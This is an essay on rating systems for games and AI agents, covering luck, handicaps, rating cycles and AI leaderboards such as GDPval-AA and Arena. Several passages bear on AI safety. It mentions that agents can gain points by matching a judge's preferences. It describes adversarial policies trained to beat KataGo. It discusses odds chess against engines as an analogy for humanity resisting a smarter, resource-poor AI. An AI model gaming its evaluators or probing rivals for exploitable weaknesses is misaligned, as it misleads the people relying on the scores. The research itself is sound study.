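The spread of ratings in a game can also show how much its results depend on luck. Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2020), in *Measuring skill and chance in games*, wanted a test that courts could use, since gambling laws often depend on whether chance predominates in a game. They started every player's rating at zero, applied Elo's update rule to large sets of results, and for each game chose the K that minimized the squared prediction errors. They then calculated the standard deviation of the ratings of everyone with at least 25 matches, which would be close to zero in a game of pure luck.

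The 50%-chess benchmark consists of 4.25 million chess games, with a random half of the results replaced by chance outcomes. These outcomes were draws as often as in real games, and a coin toss decided the rest.

| Game | Standard deviation of ratings | Expected score for a player one standard deviation better | Matches needed to put that player ahead with 75% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 279 | 83% | 1 |
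| Tennis | 219 | 78% | 1 |
| Chess | 172 | 73% | 3 |
| Tetris, two players | 96 | 63% | 7 |
| 50%-chess | 45 | 56% | 27 |
| Backgammon | 25 | 54% | 89 |
| Poker, two players | 23 | 53% | 105 |
| Crazy Eights, two players | 15 | 52% | 239 |

Poker fell well below the benchmark. Its ratings spread about as widely as those for chess with three-quarters of the results replaced by coin tosses. Yet past results predicted future ones in every two-player game that Duersch and colleagues tested, including poker. Professionals make a living from poker by playing a huge number of matches and looking for weak opponents. A poker player one standard deviation better than the opponent has about a 75% chance of being ahead after 105 matches, while a chess player with the same relative advantage can expect to score 73% in a single game.

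The definition of a match therefore affects whether a game meets the benchmark. In the poker data, a match was a small tournament that ended when one player held all the chips. German courts treat the card game skat as a game of skill if a tournament has at least 36 rounds, but the online matches in the study had three to twelve rounds, and skat fell below the benchmark.

The spread also depends on who plays. The Go results came from a website open to anyone and the tennis results from professional tournaments, so Go's wider spread doesn't prove that Go involves less luck. The fitting method matters too. Replacing half the chess results with coin tosses should shrink a 172-point gap to about 80 points, but the measured spread fell to 45. This is probably partly because a small K fits noisy results better, and a small K keeps players with short records close to their starting rating of zero.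 The measured spreads for the luckier games may therefore be too narrow, although the benchmark has the same bias.

Lambrecht (2020), in *Measuring skill and chance in different versions of Poker*, used the same method to compare fast and slow forms of one game. In the fast tournaments, players started with 500 chips instead of 1,500, faced the same forced bets and had less time for each decision. The standard deviation of ratings fell from 22.9 to 5.4 in Texas Hold'em and from 28.6 to 6.7 in Omaha, a related game where each player holds four private cards instead of two. A top-percentile Texas Hold'em player could expect to beat a bottom-percentile player 67% of the time in the slow form and 54% in the fast one. Under the square-root rule, length alone would explain the Texas Hold'em drop only if the fast tournaments were about one-eighteenth as long, which seems too short for players with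 a third of the chips. Less time to think and a different group of players may explain the rest.

### Pricing a head start

When one side has more resources, a single extra number can describe the advantage in rating points. Let D be A's lead over B on equal terms, and H the price of B's head start. A's expected score is then

**E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(D − H)/400))**

The contest is even when H equals D. Suppose A wins 76% of years when both agents start with $500, so D is 200. If B starts with $1,000 instead and A's win rate drops to 40%, the effective gap is −70 points, so the extra $500 is worth 270 points. With a larger pool, organisers can estimate H from a mix of equal and unequal contests, as they would estimate the advantage of moving first.

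The rating value of extra resources applies only near the skill level at which it was measured. Chess players have long evened games by removing one of the stronger player's pieces, a practice called giving odds. Kaufman, who has played many games at knight odds against students, estimated which opponents would make the contest even.

| Player without a knight | Opponent who breaks even | Price of the knight |
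|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 1800 | 600 |
| 1800 | 1400 | 400 |
| 1400 | 1100 | 300 |
| 1100 | 900 | 200 |

Kaufman estimates that a knight handicap is worth around 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is an International Master. Between average eight-year-olds, it may be worth only 50. Beginners lose pieces so often that one missing knight rarely decides the game, whereas a master can usually turn an extra knight into a win.

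The first table in this section shows that, between otherwise equal agents, a head start of half a standard deviation of the final margin is worth 140 points, one standard deviation is worth 290, and two are worth 650. In the vending business, a $1,000 head start that lasts to the end of the year is worth 650 points if luck gives the final lead a standard deviation of $500, but only 140 if the standard deviation is $2,000. More careful agents should gain more from the same head start because their results vary less.

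### Extra pieces against a superhuman engine

Head starts can also show how far skill makes up for a lack of resources. One amateur, who estimated his own strength at about 1100 on FIDE's scale, played Stockfish 14, a chess engine with an estimated rating of 3549. On equal terms, the Elo formula makes Stockfish a favourite by about 1.3 million to one. The amateur removed some of Stockfish's pieces and kept all of his own, to see when "brawn" would beat "brains". He had in mind a conflict between humanity and a more intelligent AI with fewer resources.

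| Missing from Stockfish's side | Amateur's extra material | Amateur's results | Implied price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 30% | 90% wins in 10 games | 2,800 |
| Two bishops | 18% | About half the games won | 2,450 |
| Rook | 14% | About 2% wins | 1,800 |
| Knight | 8% | Lost every game | No estimate |

With an extra queen, the amateur won the first three games without much difficulty. His plan was to avoid large blunders and trade pieces whenever he could. By the usual count, in which a pawn is worth one point and a queen nine, he started with 39 points against 30. Once both sides had lost their bishops and knights, he had 27 against 18. His advantage had grown from 30% to 50%, and his opponent had fewer pieces left with which to set traps.

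An extra rook helped much less. A rook starts in the corner and does little in the opening, so Stockfish could play that stage as if the sides were nearly equal. The amateur lost about 20 games before his first draw and played about 30 more before his first win.

The implied values are rough because the samples are small and the calculation relies on the Elo formula at a gap of nearly 2,450 points, far too wide to check the formula with ordinary games. The values are also many times higher than Kaufman's estimates would suggest for a player at this level.

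Stockfish's design probably explains much of the difference. It chooses moves as if the opponent will find the best reply, so it won't play a slightly worse move to tempt a beginner into a serious mistake. A human expert who is behind will take that risk. The grandmaster Aman Hambleton gave up his queen for a pawn in the first four moves of every game and still reached a rating of 2100 on the website Chess.com. He complicated positions, refused trades and relied on his opponents running short of time. The amateur's results against Stockfish therefore understate how large a handicap a skilled player can overcome.

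### Engines that learned to play from behind

The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source neural-network engine, have since trained versions for odds games. When the queen-odds version plans ahead, it assumes a fallible opponent who examines only 40 positions. A contributor to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), a forum discussion of games against Hikaru Nakamura, explains that the engine prefers the trickiest move to the strongest and avoids trading pieces. That counters the plan that beat Stockfish. In *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a player who analysed the engine's results compares facing it to playing while tired and making one blunder after another.

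The results improved quickly. In February 2024, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimated that the rook-odds version would perform at a FIDE rating of 2300 to 2500 in rapid games. In March 2025, Kaufman estimated the blitz rating a human would need on the website Lichess to break even with Leela in games with five minutes per player plus three seconds per move.

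| Missing from Leela's side, playing White | Lichess blitz rating needed to break even |
|---|---|
| Queen | 2550 |
| Rook | 3050 |
| Knight | 3200 |

Magnus Carlsen's rating on the same scale was 3131, so Kaufman expected even Carlsen to lose a match at knight odds. Some years earlier, a grandmaster had scored 80% at knight odds against Komodo, a conventional engine.

By December 2025 the Leela odds bots had played more than a million games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that they were beating grandmasters by significant margins in rapid games when giving rook odds, and that a human had to be nearly as strong as an International Master to break even with them in blitz at queen odds.

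The following March, Leela played a challenge without its queen against humans who played without a knight. After 300 blitz games against International Masters and a grandmaster, Leela had scored over 86%, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). That corresponds to a gap of more than 315 points in favour of the side with less material. Leela had not been trained for this handicap and used a network made for rook odds. The organiser then gave the humans more time, three minutes plus one second per move, and masters played more than 400 further games.

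The time control matters a great deal in these matches. The difference between classical and blitz play is usually estimated at around 500 points, and it appears to be larger in odds games, based on the Jerusalem event. More time to think helps a human with an extra piece, who mainly needs to avoid mistakes.

Against the amateur, Stockfish without a queen performed at a rating of about 700. Leela without a queen performs near the level of an International Master in blitz, perhaps 1,600 points higher. Fast play may account for 500 or more of those points, but a large part of the difference probably comes from Leela having learned to play from behind. The number of rating points a player loses by playing without a queen therefore depends on the player as well as the opponent.

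### Is the world more forgiving than chess?

Real contests may reward resources more than chess does. One careless move can lose a game of chess, but most workable plans in business or war leave some margin for error, so a slightly worse plan often works nearly as well. Luck also limits what skill can do in a single attempt. A brilliant forecaster can't predict the weather on a particular day next year much better than a novice can, so they have little advantage in a contest that depends on it. Resource differences can also be far greater than the 30% that beat Stockfish. The amateur chess player concluded that a large enough imbalance will always defeat even the most intelligent player, though he accepted that his games couldn't show how large it would have to be outside chess.

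On the other side, chess forbids most of what a skilled agent with few resources would try first. A player can't recruit the opponent's pieces, hide, raise money, or put off the game until conditions improve. The world also allows far more actions than chess does, including inventions nobody has thought of yet, so a better agent has more chances to find something its rival missed. Some critics of the amateur's argument add that humans may be closer to beginners than to masters at acting in the world, in which case they would often use their extra resources badly.

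The odds games partly support each view. A weak player with an extra queen beat a superhuman engine, but a better-prepared engine could beat masters from a similar position. Neither result measures how much skill extra money, soldiers or information can make up for outside chess.

The length of the contest may settle some of the disagreement, because in the world, unlike in chess, an agent can use early gains to acquire more resources. Suppose B starts with twice as much money as A, but A's business grows by 3% a month and B's by 2%. After one year B still has about 1.8 times A's money. A catches up after 71 months and leads comfortably after ten years. If luck is small, one-year contests will put B hundreds of points above A, and ten-year contests will put A hundreds of points above B. A test of whether the world is forgiving would have to vary both the head start and the length, and estimate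 a separate H for each combination.

### What to report with a rating

Every published rating should state the length of the contest, the amount of luck, and the resources on each side, including computing time. For the vending business, the statement could look like this:

| Condition | What to state |
|---|---|
| Length | 365 days, with about 400 decisions per agent |
| Noise | The same agent's final balance varies by $2,000 (one standard deviation) between repeated years, half of the variance due to location |
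| Resources | $500 and the same tools for both agents |
| Computing time | Ten hours per agent on the same type of processor |
| Price of a head start | An extra $500 is worth 270 points, measured between agents rated 1500 and 1700 |

The organisers can measure the noise by running the same agent many times under the same conditions. Also running it at several locations will show how much of the luck is shared across the whole year and would not average out in a longer contest. A reader can use these figures to estimate the gap over a shorter or longer period, though only roughly, as the FIBS results show.

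Computing time is easy to overlook because it can change while the agent's name stays the same. Leela's odds bots share their hardware among all the games in progress, and when demand reached 6,000 to 7,000 games a day, the shortage of computing power per game became a problem. A player who wins on a busy day has therefore beaten a weaker opponent. If an agent's computing time can vary this much, organisers should either hold it constant or rate each setting as a separate agent.

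## Testing whether one number is enough

Even when the conditions of a contest are stated, a single rating can describe the agents in it only if their results are transitive and additive. Transitivity means that if A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Additivity is a stricter assumption, that the gap between A and C equals the A–B gap plus the B–C gap. The organisers have to check both assumptions, because fitting software will produce a list of ratings even if neither is true.

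### Cycles, and gaps that don't add up

Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time. Each agent wins half its contests, so Elo gives all three the same rating and predicts 50% for every pair. Every prediction is wrong by 20 percentage points, and more results won't reduce the error.

A rating can also predict the wrong win rate when the ranking is clear. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, Elo predicts that A will beat C 69% of the time. In practice, A might beat C only 60% of the time, or as often as 90%.

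One calculation detects both problems. It converts the three win rates into rating gaps and adds them, from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. If ratings can account for the results, the total is zero, because each rating is added once and subtracted once.

| A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | Loop total | Best predictions from one rating each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 0 | 60%, 60%, 69% |
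| 60% | 60% | 60% | 70 | 57%, 57%, 63% |
| 60% | 60% | 90% | −241 | 68%, 68%, 82% |
| 70% | 70% | 30% | 442 | 50%, 50%, 50% |

The predictions assume that every pair competes equally often. Large cycles take fewer contests to detect than small ones. By the standard-error formula given earlier, a loop total of 442 reaches two standard errors after about ten contests per pair, while a total of 70 takes about 300.

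Luck alone can stop rating gaps from adding up. Suppose again that a flood or a lawsuit decides 30% of years at random, and that ratings describe the other years perfectly. If A beats B in 75% of all years, it must win six in seven of the undisturbed ones, odds of 6:1. If B has the same advantage over C, A's odds against C in an undisturbed year are 36:1. Elo would add the two 191-point gaps and predict that A beats C in 90% of all years, but A does so in only 83%.

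Cycles can appear even between agents that never interact. Suppose three agents run separate vending businesses, and each agent's profit is one of three equally likely amounts. A earns $2,000, $4,000 or $9,000, B earns $1,000, $6,000 or $8,000, and C earns $3,000, $5,000 or $7,000. All three average $5,000, yet A earns more than B in five of the nine possible combinations, B earns more than C in five, and C earns more than A in five. Such a cycle can't happen if profits follow bell curves, because the agent with the higher average then wins more than half the time. But if some agents' profits vary more than others', the rating gaps implied by their win rates still won't add up.

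### Splitting a win table into ratings and cycles

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* extends the loop check to a pool of any size. It converts each win rate to log-odds, which are rating gaps in different units, and rates each agent by its average gap against the whole pool, counting its gap against itself as zero. The cyclic part of the table is whatever the rating differences don't explain. Ratings can reproduce the table exactly only if the loop total is zero for every group of three agents.

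If A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% and A beats C 90%, the direct gaps are 70, 70 and 382 points. A's rating is (70 + 382) / 3 = 151, B's is 0 and C's is −151. These ratings put A 151 points above B, but the direct gap is only 70, which leaves 81 points in B's favour. The same calculation leaves about 80 points in C's favour against B, and 80 in A's favour against C. These remainders form a small cycle, although the results themselves contain none.

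To predict results that include cycles, the paper gives each agent two extra numbers, u and v, as well as a rating R. The predicted gap between agents i and j is

gap = R_i − R_j + (u_i × v_j − v_i × u_j)

If each agent's u and v are plotted as the coordinates of a point, three agents spaced evenly around a circle each have the same advantage over the next, as in rock-paper-scissors. The paper applied this method to eight Go programs, including three that formed a cycle. Two of those three were versions of AlphaGo, one using only its value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other using only its policy network, which suggests moves. The third was an older program called Zen.

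| Result | Actual | Elo | With u and v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version beats policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The extended version got all three right, but it used three numbers per program, or 24 in all, to describe 28 pairs. That shows it can represent a cycle, but is little evidence of how well it would predict a new pairing.

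### Copies of an agent can change everyone's rating

Adding copies of an agent to the pool can change the rating gaps between the others if results are partly cyclic, but not if they are perfectly additive. In the 70% cycle, all three agents start with equal ratings. If nine copies of C join, each an even match for the original, B usually beats all ten and A usually loses to them, so the fitted ratings put B 218 points above A. That gap implies that B will beat A 78% of the time, although A still wins 70% of their contests. Something similar can happen when a company enters ten versions of one AI model, or a league of lawyers includes ten from the same firm.

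*Re-evaluating Evaluation* proposes a remedy called Nash averaging. In this method, two hypothetical coaches each choose a mix of agents, in any proportions. A coach's payoff is the average log-odds that an agent from their mix beats one from the other coach's. At equilibrium, neither coach can gain by changing their mix. If there are several equilibrium mixes, the method uses the most evenly spread one. Each agent's score is its average log-odds of beating an agent from that mix.

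In the original cycle, the mix contains a third of each agent, and all three score zero. With ten copies of C, the copies split C's third, and every agent still scores zero. If one agent beats all the others, the mix contains only that agent, so every other agent's score depends only on its results against that agent.

The paper applied a version of this to 20 players, mostly AI programs, on 54 Atari video games, with one coach choosing the players and the other choosing the games hardest for them. Human performance tied for first with the best programs. The paper concluded that the usual collection of games had favoured the programs, and that the programs had not yet surpassed people.

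That conclusion depends on accepting the hardest mix of games as the right one. Nash averaging is more useful for revealing weaknesses that an average hides than for predicting ordinary results. One practical drawback is that a small change in the results can make the equilibrium mix change sharply.

### When the order holds but the gaps don't

*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) shows that Elo can rank agents in the wrong order even without a cycle. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. A is favored against both, so it should rank first. But when all pairs meet equally often, the fitted ratings rank agents by average win rate, which is 70% for B and 55% for A. The fit puts B 77 points ahead of A and predicts that B will beat A 61% of the time.

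An agent can have a higher total win rate than a rival that usually beats it, even without extreme results. If A beats both B and C with probability g, B's win rates add up to more than A's whenever B beats C more often than 3g − 1. For g = 55%, that is any win rate above 65%. Which agent is better then depends on the opponent. A company that expects to face C in court should hire B, even though A usually beats B.

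Bertrand and colleagues suggest two numbers for each agent, strength and consistency:

gap between A and B = consistency of A × consistency of B × (strength of A − strength of B)

An agent with high consistency reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. With low consistency, its win rates against both are closer to 50%, as they would be if luck affected its results more. Strength alone determines which agent is favored, so the formula can make win rates more or less lopsided but cannot create a cycle, in which A is favored over B, B over C, and C over A.

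With only three agents, six numbers will fit almost any three win rates, so the model has to be tested on pairs that were not used to fit it. Bertrand and colleagues hid 20% of the entries in each win table, fitted several models to the rest and compared their predictions with the hidden results. They began with artificial tables that mixed a perfectly additive game with a perfectly cyclic one. The models with extra numbers per agent could represent both cycles and differences in consistency. The errors reported here are the square roots of the published mean squared errors.

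| Weight on the additive game | Typical error, one number per agent | Two numbers | Four numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 points | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 10 percentage points | 10 | 3 |
| 50% | 19 | 18 | 5 |
| 25% | 25 | 11 | 2 |
| 0% | 28 | 0 | 0 |

Giving cyclic play a weight of one quarter made Elo's predictions wrong by ten percentage points, and adding a second number per agent barely helped. In tables of results from games between computer players, the extra numbers improved predictions most where cycles were common. When the results were pure noise, the extra numbers made predictions worse because the model fitted the noise. An extra number is therefore worth adding only if it improves predictions for pairs held out from fitting.

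The same researchers also analysed 4.7 million online chess games between strong players and 1.7 million games of the strategy game StarCraft II. When they kept only pairs of chess players who had met more than 80 times, they found a fully transitive order. StarCraft looked less transitive than chess, even among pairs who had played over 200 games. Chess therefore seems well suited to a single rating, at least for ranking players, but people who have played each other more than 80 times are unlikely to be a typical sample.

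### Do cycles disappear at high skill?

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that cycles are most common at intermediate skill levels. In the spinning top, height represents skill and width represents the number of different styles that beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom, where players lose to everyone, wide in the middle, and narrow again at the top. They reason that people enjoy games in which practice helps and several styles are playable, and that style matters less as players improve.

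Go provably has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Two players could use their early moves to signal which strategy each is following, then win or resign according to a list agreed in advance, although nobody would play that way in earnest.

The evidence for the spinning-top shape comes from nine games. Eight are small board games, such as tic-tac-toe and Go on a 3×3 board. For each, Czarnecki and colleagues created about 1,000 players by varying how far a search program looked ahead and how it chose moves at random. Some of the players tried to lose. The researchers found the equilibrium mix for the whole pool, removed the players in it, and repeated this with those who remained. The number of players removed in each round measures the amount of cycling at that level. This number peaked in the middle and shrank towards the top.

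On such small boards, a deep search can play perfectly, so the best players had little room to differ. The ninth game was StarCraft II, and its 900 players came from the training of the AI system AlphaStar. Those players had trained specifically to beat earlier ones, and the researchers caution that the shape may reflect the training process more than the game.

Evidence from human play supports the same conclusion but is also limited. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, used more than a billion online games and found the most cycles at ratings of 1300 to 1700, with fewer above that. However, they compared rating bands, such as all players near 1500, and a band's average results can hide cycles between individuals. They also used Elo's own predictions for bands that had not played each other, and those predictions can't reveal a failure of Elo. *JiangJun*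 (2023) reports a spinning-top shape for human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

Go provides a counterexample. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents trained specifically to beat KataGo, the strongest public Go program, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. They won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 600 points in their favour. Yet they lost to amateur players, whom KataGo would beat easily. These results form a cycle, which no rating system with one number per player can describe.

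Patching the weakness has proved difficult. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences on versions of KataGo up to May 2024 and on related programs.

KataGo's developer had added positions from the original attack to its training, and the program no longer lost to the original opponent. But a newly trained opponent won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version. Another won 56% against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 128 times as many positions per move.

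Tseng and colleagues also alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, but lost 81% of its games to a new attacker trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power. Using a different type of neural network from KataGo's didn't solve the problem either.

These results don't contradict the spinning-top measurements, which covered general-purpose players and one training league, but they limit what can be concluded from those measurements. A high rating shows that an agent does well against the kinds of opponent in the pool, not that it can withstand a rival who has studied it. KataGo's opponents trained by repeatedly playing a fixed copy of the program, and anyone can practise against a public AI model similarly. A person or company, by contrast, would usually notice a pattern of losses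 and change tactics.

### Refitting ratings by type of task

A cycle can also come from mixing different kinds of task. Suppose vending years are equally likely to be quiet, disrupted or crowded with rivals. From best to worst, the ranking is A, B, C in quiet years; B, C, A in disrupted years; and C, A, B in crowded years. If adjacent ranks are always 400 points apart, Elo fits each kind of year perfectly. Over all years, though, A beats B 61% of the time, B beats C 61%, and C beats A 61%. Fitting a separate rating for each kind of year removes the cycle.

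*SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) gives a real example of how much this kind of refitting can change. The researchers had ten AI models play 22 social games whose rules decided every result, and fitted Elo-scale ratings to the 18 competitive games. The models ranged from very small ones to GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o, and none was among the strongest of 2026. The researchers then refitted the ratings separately for each type of game. In hidden-role games, such as Werewolves, players must find secret opponents. The matrix games are short repeated choices, such as rock-paper-scissors, and the two economic games involve bargaining and trading.

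| Model | Overall | Hidden-role | Bluffing | Matrix | Economic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 1122 | 1139 | 1082 | 1123 | 1163 |
| GPT-4o | 1066 | 1115 | 1055 | 1020 | 983 |
| Gemma3-27B | 1019 | 1053 | 954 | 1000 | 1011 |
| Gemma3-4B | 955 | 903 | 1019 | 1055 | 1000 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 922 | 857 | 1003 | 975 | 1016 |

GPT-5-mini ranked first in every column, but the order of the other models varied. Gemma3-27B was 150 points above the smaller Gemma3-4B in hidden-role games but 65 points below it in bluffing games. Qwen3-1.7B ranked last overall but second in the economic games.

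To compare the ranking from each type of game with the overall ranking, He and colleagues used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.96 for hidden-role games, 0.55 for matrix games, 0.47 for bluffing games and 0.04 for economic games. Random error could explain some of these differences, especially with only two economic games, so the researchers split the games of each type into random halves and checked how well the two rankings agreed. If each type measured the same skill as the overall rating, apart from random error, the correlations for matrix, bluffing and economic games should have been about 0.94, 0.95 and 0.82.

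Results can also differ by role within a game. In Resistance, where a few spies try to sabotage a group's missions, GPT-5-mini had a rating of 1296 as a loyal member and 1076 as a spy.

The overall rating nonetheless passed a common test. He and colleagues grouped each model's opponents into stronger, similar and weaker ones, and compared its win rate against each group with Elo's prediction. The two figures were within two percentage points in 21 of 25 cases. But they had fitted the ratings to these same results, and averaging over all the games and several opponents hides the differences that refitting reveals. A rating can therefore match a model's record across the whole collection of games and still be wrong about which model is more likely to win a negotiation.

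The spread of ratings also grew with longer play. The standard deviation of the ten models' ratings was 26 points in single-round games, 53 in games with a fixed number of rounds, and 89 in games that continued until a player or team had won. This fits the earlier finding that longer contests widen gaps, but each group contained different games, so length may not be the only cause. In a more controlled experiment, removing only the discussion phase from Werewolves shrank the gap between the best and worst models from 725 points to 232, while the order stayed nearly the same. A profile of ratings therefore needs separate evidence on the order and on the size of the gaps.

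### A test procedure

Organisers should choose which pairs to hold out before fitting the ratings. With 20 agents there are 190 pairs, so holding out 20% means hiding all the results for 38 of them. Hiding a few contests from every pair is a weaker test, because the fit already uses other results between the same two agents. Some of the hidden pairs should be far apart in skill, since small failures of additivity build up along a chain of comparisons. The remaining pairs must still connect all the agents.

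The organisers then fit one rating per agent and compare predicted with observed scores for the hidden pairs. Suppose the favourites in a group of pairs have a predicted score of 76% but score 68% in 400 contests. The standard error from luck is about two percentage points, so the prediction is off by almost four standard errors. Even allowing for some uncertainty in the ratings, the true skill gap is probably smaller than the ratings imply. If an agent repeatedly scores better than predicted against one type of opponent, that suggests a cycle or a difference in style.

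Cycles need a separate check because 20 agents form 1,140 groups of three, and some will look cyclic by luck. To estimate how many, the organisers repeatedly simulate results from the fitted ratings, with the same number of contests for each pair, and count the cycles. If the real results contain more cycles than 95% of the simulations, luck is an unlikely explanation.

The organisers should next refit the ratings separately for each kind of task and compare the rankings, using random halves of the data to see how much disagreement to expect by chance. They should also remove near-identical agents and refit, since large changes would show that the ratings depend on which agents entered. If rivals will have a reason to look for weaknesses, somebody should also try to train or hire an opponent to beat the top agent, because ordinary contests could miss such an opponent.

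| What the tests show | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Predictions hold for hidden pairs, and all kinds of task give similar orders | One rating |
| Predictions hold within each kind of task, but the orders differ | A profile with one rating for each kind, and the weights behind any overall figure |
| The order holds, but the gaps don't add | A ranking, plus direct win rates for the pairs that matter, or strength and consistency if they predict better |
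| Cycles remain within a single kind of task and affect decisions | No rating, only the table of win rates |

How much error is acceptable depends on the decision. If an owner only wants to choose the better of two agents, predicting a 76% win rate when the true rate is 68% leads to the same choice. But the same error would make a losing bet look about fair to an owner who risks $3 to win $1 on the better agent.

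### One rating or several for action in general?

Nearly all this evidence comes from games, and the real world may not behave the same way. The spinning-top argument applies to games that people choose to play because practice improves their results, and nobody selected business or war on that basis. Czarnecki and colleagues found a different shape in Blotto, a theoretical game in which two players divide their forces between several fields. The groups of strategies that beat one another kept growing as skill increased. Dividing a budget between markets or an army between fronts resembles Blotto.

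Most real-world action has no direct opponent, so counter-strategies matter less. If two agents run separate businesses and their results roughly follow bell curves, the one with the higher average will usually win, so a rating should get the order right. The gaps between ratings are less reliable because agents take different amounts of risk and some years depend mostly on luck. In lawsuits, markets and security, opponents can look for a particular agent's weaknesses, and the Go results suggest that even a very large lead in ordinary contests may not protect the agent.

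The most sensible starting point is therefore a profile, with one rating for each kind of task and a combined rating only where the weights are clear. Yudkowsky describes a rating as one large arrow that sums up many small ones, and a profile has a separate large arrow for each kind of situation. These arrows may point the same way, as they did for GPT-5-mini, which led in every type of social game. Such an agent can reasonably rank first overall under any weights, but no single number describes its lead over GPT-4o, which was 24 points in hidden-role games and 180 in economic ones.

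## Ratings in use for professional work, AI agents and robots

Several organisations rate AI systems on office work, coding, running a business, controlling robots and driving. Some collect pairwise comparisons and fit Elo-type ratings, so the rating gap between two agents converts into a win rate. Others publish scores that look like Elo ratings but are calculated differently, so their gaps don't convert into win rates. Most rely on a person or an AI model to decide which agent did better, so an agent can gain points by matching the judge's preferences.

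### Office work

OpenAI's GDPval (2025), by Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues, is a collection of tasks from 44 occupations in nine major industries. In one task, a touring band's sound technician has to draw a one-page stage plot, with icons for the microphones, amplifiers and monitors and numbered lists of inputs and outputs. Experts compare an AI model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, says the initial results showed that the best models were approaching the quality of experts' work and could do certain tasks about 100 times faster at a fraction of the cost.

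Results like these convert into a rating gap whose size depends on how ties are counted. Suppose experts prefer the model's work in 40 pairs out of 100, prefer the professional's in 50, and call the other 10 ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives the model a score of 45%, which puts it 35 points below the professional. Reporting that the model "won or tied" half the time would suggest that the two were level. Because the tasks span 44 occupations, "the professional" is a different person from task to task, so the gap compares the model with a group.

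Artificial Analysis uses the same tasks to compare AI models with one another. In its version, GDPval-AA, each model can browse the web and run commands on a computer, and ratings come from blind comparisons of the finished files. When the company added the test to its index of AI models in January 2026, the AI model Gemini 3 Pro judged each pair as a win, a loss or a tie. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* currently anchors the scale by setting DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600.

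| Model | Rating | Expected score against the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 1866 ± 26 | 82% |
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 1857 ± 25 | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Kimi) | 1856 ± 27 | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 1830 ± 27 | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 1733 ± 24 | 68% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1730 ± 18 | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September 2026, two months after Claude Opus 5, and is rated 136 points higher. That gap means odds of 2.19:1 and an expected score of 69%, so on tasks like these the judge should prefer the newer model's files about 69 times in 100, counting ties as half. We can't infer from the gap whether either model's files are good enough to send to a client, because one stage plot can still win when both leave out a microphone. We also can't infer how either model compares with a human technician, because these ratings compare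 AI models only with each other.

The order at the top is also uncertain. If the published ranges are 95% ranges and the errors are independent, the rating difference between two of the leading models has a 95% range of about ±37 points. Fable 5.2 is 36 points behind the leader, so even those two could have the same true rating.

Ratings from different dates need even more care, because the scale can change. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a GDPval-AA rating of 1932 for Claude Fable 5, well above the current leader's 1866. In September, the company changed the anchor and the way it samples comparisons to keep ratings steadier as new models join (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The two ratings are therefore on different scales, and the difference between them is meaningless.

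In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GDPval-AA from its main index and kept a newer test of office work, AA-Briefcase, with a weight of 15%. AA-Briefcase has 91 private tasks in four scenarios, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Its Elo rating combines pairwise comparisons of task success (graded against a list of requirements), quality of analysis, and quality of presentation.

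On AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis ranks Claude Sonnet 5.5 first at 1811, ahead of Opus 5.5 at 1796 and Fable 5.2 at 1781. Opus trails Sonnet by 15 points on this test but leads it by 28 on GDPval-AA. Under the same assumptions as before, the GDPval-AA lead could be between −7 and 63 points, and the AA-Briefcase deficit between 1 and 29. Both results are consistent with Opus being a few points weaker. Price probably matters more than these rating differences when choosing between the two models.

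### AI agents working for real users

Arena, formerly LMArena, builds its older leaderboards by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to visitors' votes, using its open-source *Arena-Rank* code. In June 2026 the site added Agent Mode, in which an AI model plans and carries out a whole job, such as building a website, by searching the web, running commands and writing files. A session can last hundreds of turns. Arena stopped asking visitors to vote between two agents in this mode and built its ranking another way.

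Each new session gets one randomly chosen model, and the user doesn't find out which. Arena (2026) then works out from the record of the session how well things went, and calculates

**effect of a model = its average outcome − the average outcome if every model were equally likely**

Assigning sessions to models at random makes the comparison fair, as giving two rivals the same task would, because over many sessions no model gets easier users or jobs. Suppose users confirm that the job is done in 70% of sessions with model A, 60% with B and 50% with C. The average is 60%, so the models' effects relative to that average are +10, 0 and −10 percentage points. If a fourth model joins and succeeds 80% of the time, the average rises to 65%, and A's effect falls to +5 although A hasn't changed. The difference between A and B is still 10 points, so it is safer to rely on differences between models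 on the same date than on individual scores.

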